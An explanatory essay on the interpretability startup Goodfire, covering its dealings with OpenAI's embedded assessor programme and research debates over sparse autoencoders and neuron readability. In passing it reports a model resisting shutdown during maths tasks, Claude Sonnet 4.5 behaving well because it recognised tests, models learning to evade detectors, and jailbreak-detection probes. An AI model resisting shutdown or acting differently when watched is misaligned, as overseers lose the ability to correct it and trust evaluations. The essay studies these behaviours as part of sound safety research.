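In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that they discussed "a possible acquisition or partnership", and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who by then worked at Goodfire.

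The talks did not lead to a sale. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) relayed a report that Goodfire had refused because it thought it could be more valuable without a deal, and he invited readers to draw their own conclusions about its motives. The price under discussion was at least four times the February valuation. The offer is another sign of commercial success, since it shows how much a leading laboratory wanted Goodfire's skills. The refusal is weak evidence against the worry about profit. Founders who cared only about a quick return would have found that price hard to turn down, but those who expected the company to be worth even more would also have refused.

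On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four groups that study AI models, Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company as outside assessors. Goodfire's researchers would use its platform to examine the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor training, find faults and improve alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend).

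This agreement is the best evidence in the later record against Hobbhahn's prediction that customers would draw a company away from the riskiest models. Goodfire had become valuable enough for one of the few developers of such models to give it access. The agreement is also roughly what Ho had hoped for in 2023, when he wrote that companies could start with short-term problems and reach the long-term ones later.

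It is unclear how much the assessors will be able to see. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes researchers who thought the programme fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

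Goodfire's role is also less like an auditor's than Apollo's is. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Apollo also has commercial interests, as its website now advertises a product called Watcher.

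Contract work can still make a model safer, and OpenAI's researchers are best placed to fix what Goodfire finds. But Goodfire now has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, whose models it is supposed to examine and which had recently talked about buying it. The programme's rules cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, so OpenAI evidently recognised the general problem.

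## The bet that interpretability could be made useful

Goodfire's researchers can help OpenAI only if they learn something from a model's internals that OpenAI could not learn more easily another way. In 2024 nobody knew whether they could, and McGrath had started the company partly to find out.

### Why the founders thought 2024 was the moment

Interpretability was unfashionable for a long time, McGrath said on The Cognitive Revolution. Many people thought that a neural network contained nothing meaningful, or that nobody could find it if it did. Evidence against this built up slowly. Researchers noticed that they could do a kind of arithmetic with the lists of numbers that networks use for words. For example, the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the step from "man" to "woman". Labenz recalled that in 2017 OpenAI had trained a network only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews,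 and had found one neuron that distinguished positive reviews from negative ones as well as the best systems of the time.

Most neurons were much messier, but McGrath thought the kind of mess was a clue. There would be little hope of decoding a neuron that responded to everything, but if it responded to two, three or four unrelated things, like his car wheels and cat ears, the network was probably mixing a manageable number of concepts. He gave much of the credit for pursuing this to Chris Olah, whose group at Anthropic eventually tried a very wide SAE. It separated the concepts far better than most people had expected. McGrath compared earlier researchers to Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who drew brain cells one at a time under a microscope. With SAEs, researchers could do something more like sequencing in bulk.

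SAEs also gave researchers metrics to compete on, such as how much of the model's performance remains when the SAE's imperfect reconstruction replaces the original activations, and how many features are active at once on average. McGrath was pleased, because machine learning researchers are very good at improving a number once they have one. However, an SAE with better scores isn't necessarily more useful.

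Golden Gate Claude then showed the public what a feature could do in a working model. McGrath didn't know exactly how Anthropic had built it, but the simplest method would be to apply the edit that Goodfire later used in its preview to one feature. Claude could still hold conversations after the edit, so researchers could evidently change one concept in a large model without breaking the rest. A chatbot fixated on a bridge had little practical use, however, and McGrath spoke of some 34 million features that users could not adjust.

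Outsiders couldn't do this to Claude, because Anthropic doesn't release it for download. Goodfire could instead work on Llama 3, a capable model. The larger laboratories had also published many of the techniques for training SAEs, including how to stop features from becoming permanently inactive.

Balsam wanted engineers to be able to debug models the way they debug other software. In the long run he wanted interpretability to be "the default", so that nobody would release a model they did not understand. McGrath added a scientific aim. A model that predicts the weather or the shape of a protein better than any human theory probably contains information that the theories lack, and he wanted to extract it.

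These aims require very different amounts of understanding. An engineer can fix one fault while knowing little about the rest of the model, and a biologist can check a surprising idea from a model in the laboratory. But someone who wants assurance that a model is safe to release has to know they haven't missed anything important. Goodfire could therefore succeed with customers and still fall well short of Balsam's long-term goal.

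### McGrath's doubts

Labenz asked the founders what a sceptic could still say. McGrath began with the possibility that people may never understand some of a model's concepts. He thought sceptics had been retreating to weaker claims for years. They had first said that models contained no understandable concepts, then that the ones people found weren't important, and then that subtler and subtler ones might still not be understood. He accepted that researchers had started with the easy cases and that some concepts would be very hard to understand. But people had worked out relativity and built rockets, so he thought "never" was a very strong claim.

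When Labenz asked what an uninterpretable feature would look like, McGrath described one that mattered, because the model broke without it, but whose causes and effects made no sense however long anyone studied them. He didn't know whether anyone had ever found one, though people had given up on interpreting features after a short time.

He also accepted that understanding might never be worth the effort. He said only that this was partly a question of scale, which is a weak answer. Relativity doesn't change while physicists study it, but AI companies replace their models every few months, so an explanation that takes years may come too late to help.

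The last doubt was that some other method might always work better, such as fine-tuning (training a finished model further on examples of the desired behaviour). McGrath thought this unlikely. He said training on human ratings had worked well in some ways but was a brittle way to control a model. He borrowed a friend's comparison to wheat, which farmers improved quite a lot over centuries by keeping the plants they liked, and which genetic engineers can now change directly.

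The comparison assumes that the engineer knows what a gene does and what else it affects. In Goodfire's pirate experiment, the model got its astronomy wrong as the researchers strengthened its accent, which suggests that this knowledge was still patchy. McGrath said that if he had believed the doubts very strongly, he would have been doing something else.

### DeepMind tests SAEs against simpler methods

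Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on SAEs. In his 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024, because the team was improving its scores without knowing whether the improvements helped with anything. The team then looked for a task that even people with no interest in interpretability would care about.

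Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who belong to that team, chose detecting harmful requests, including requests that a user had disguised with a jailbreak. They compared two kinds of probe on Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. A linear probe gives each activation a weight and adds them up:

score = w·x + b

A linear probe is trained on a model's activations without any information about what the individual numbers mean. A sparse SAE probe is trained on only k of the SAE's features instead. The researchers expected the linear probe to do well on familiar kinds of prompt. They thought the SAE probe might do better on unfamiliar ones, because it would rely on a few real concepts and be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

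They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that the probes had not seen. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a nasty instruction in capital letters. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit even its training examples. A probe that used about 20 features did very well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

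Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructed activations. On unfamiliar prompts, these probes scored 0.048 lower than probes trained on the original activations, or 0.039 lower after the SAE's extra training. The SAE was evidently losing some of the information needed for the task.

SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. A feature for question marks distinguished the two groups of prompts well, and the researchers realised that only the harmless group contained questions. They fixed the data before making the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. Smith and colleagues were cautious about generalising from one bad result on one task, partly because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. But other groups were getting similar results.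 Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match SAEs even at spotting flaws in a dataset. The DeepMind team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, though it kept them as a tool.

A later experiment shows why the scores researchers preferred had been a poor guide. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

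Nanda came to think that SAEs are good for suggesting explanations when a researcher doesn't know what is going on, but do worse than simpler methods when the researcher already knows which concept to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues draw the same distinction in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026). Goodfire's early product, Ember, was mostly used in the second situation, since customers usually arrived with a concept in mind, such as refusals or pirates. The DeepMind results count heavily against SAEs as a general solution, but much less against the founders' wider bet on interpretability, because linear probes also read a model's activations.

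Nanda also gave up on fully reverse-engineering models. In July 2025 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that people shouldn't expect any field of safety research to offer certainty that a model isn't deceptive, and that interpretability should be one safeguard among several. Wiblin suggested one reason was that even if researchers understood 90% of a model, the deception could be in the rest.

Two cases had impressed Nanda with how far simple methods could go. In one, his team investigated a model that interfered with attempts to shut it down while it was working through maths problems. They read the reasoning it wrote out before acting, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, it stopped resisting.

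The other case was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appeared to behave perfectly in safety tests because it could tell they were tests. The researchers subtracted the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test from its activations on a prompt about talking to a real user, and removed the difference from the model as it ran. Claude then seemed to stop treating the tests as tests. This was useful safety work and needed no SAE, but any assurance that the model was safe still had to come from the tests.

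### Goodfire moves on from SAEs

Goodfire's best answer to the third doubt came in 2026 with *Features as Rewards*, a paper by Prasad and colleagues that combined interpretability with the kind of training McGrath had hoped to improve on. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* cites the paper as an example of designing better models. The researchers wanted the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to make up fewer facts. They trained probes to read its activations and mark claims that it had probably invented. The model could then withdraw or correct each marked claim, other probes scored the attempt, and the researchers used those scores as the reward for further training. The trained model was 58% less likely than the original to state invented facts when the probes ran alongside it, and it did about as well as before on standard benchmarks.

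In the wheat analogy, this is still selective breeding, but with a better test for which plants to keep. Customers have a clear reason to pay for it, but it provides limited assurance because 42 of every 100 inventions remain, and the probes detect only a kind of fault that the researchers already had in mind. Training against a detector can also teach a model to evade it. Goodfire tried to prevent this by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so that the model in training could not hide an invention just by changing its own activations.

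By March 2026, when Balsam and McGrath returned to Labenz's podcast, they had moved beyond SAEs. Goodfire was studying what it calls neural geometry, the shapes that activations form. One example is a small model that learns to drive a car in a simulated landscape. The car's position changes smoothly, so a curve represents it naturally, whereas a list of separate features would break it into pieces. Goodfire's *intentional design* sets out the company's larger aim of using interpretability to guide how models develop. Most of the founders' plan survived the move away from SAEs. Balsam had talked in 2024 about designing models instead of growing them, and had also predicted that working systems would combine several techniques.

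### Cammarata's essay and its critics

The founders started out believing that networks tangle their concepts together. The introduction to Sequoia Capital's interview with Ho, *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, credits his team with untangling them. In October 2026 their colleague Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons had been mostly readable all along.

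Researchers call this supposed tangling superposition, and Cammarata had helped to establish the idea. In 2019 he and Olah found a car feature in the image model InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks they misread it, because no later part of the network recovers the car feature from that combination of neurons. He also says that a famous neuron that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars was detecting a V shape they share.

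He also retrained the image model with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version's last layer, 99–100% of neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original's. Smaller versions used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things in one neuron as superposition would predict.

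For language models his evidence is more preliminary. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open model, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Some apparently unrelated jobs had developed from one another. One neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how strictly one defines a single job and whether one counts weak responses.

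*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this. It found that neurons did as well as SAE features at describing a model's computation with few parts. Cammarata and the founders may also both have been right, because McGrath's argument in 2024 was about the 4,096 numbers that Llama passes between layers, while Cammarata studies the neurons inside the layers. Linsefors, in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), expects something like superposition in the numbers passed between layers but not in the neurons.

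The critics mostly object to what people concluded from the essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three of their views. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture. Christopher Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Potts had defended the field against dismissive critics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression.

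Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, just as a person can know what every word in a book means and still not follow the argument. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), researchers looked for small groups of neurons that work together in an 8-billion-parameter Llama. On only 10.3% of new prompts, groups of at most 128 neurons passed their tests in at least one layer.

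The number of neurons is also a problem. Goodfire's companion paper, by Curt Tigges and co-authors, reported that one model's prediction error rose by only 2.9% when it kept just the strongest 320 of every 4,096 neurons in the parts they tested. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but many more of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An engineer tracing one fault for a customer may need to understand only a few of those neurons, but ruling out deception requires accounting for all of them, including what they do in combination.
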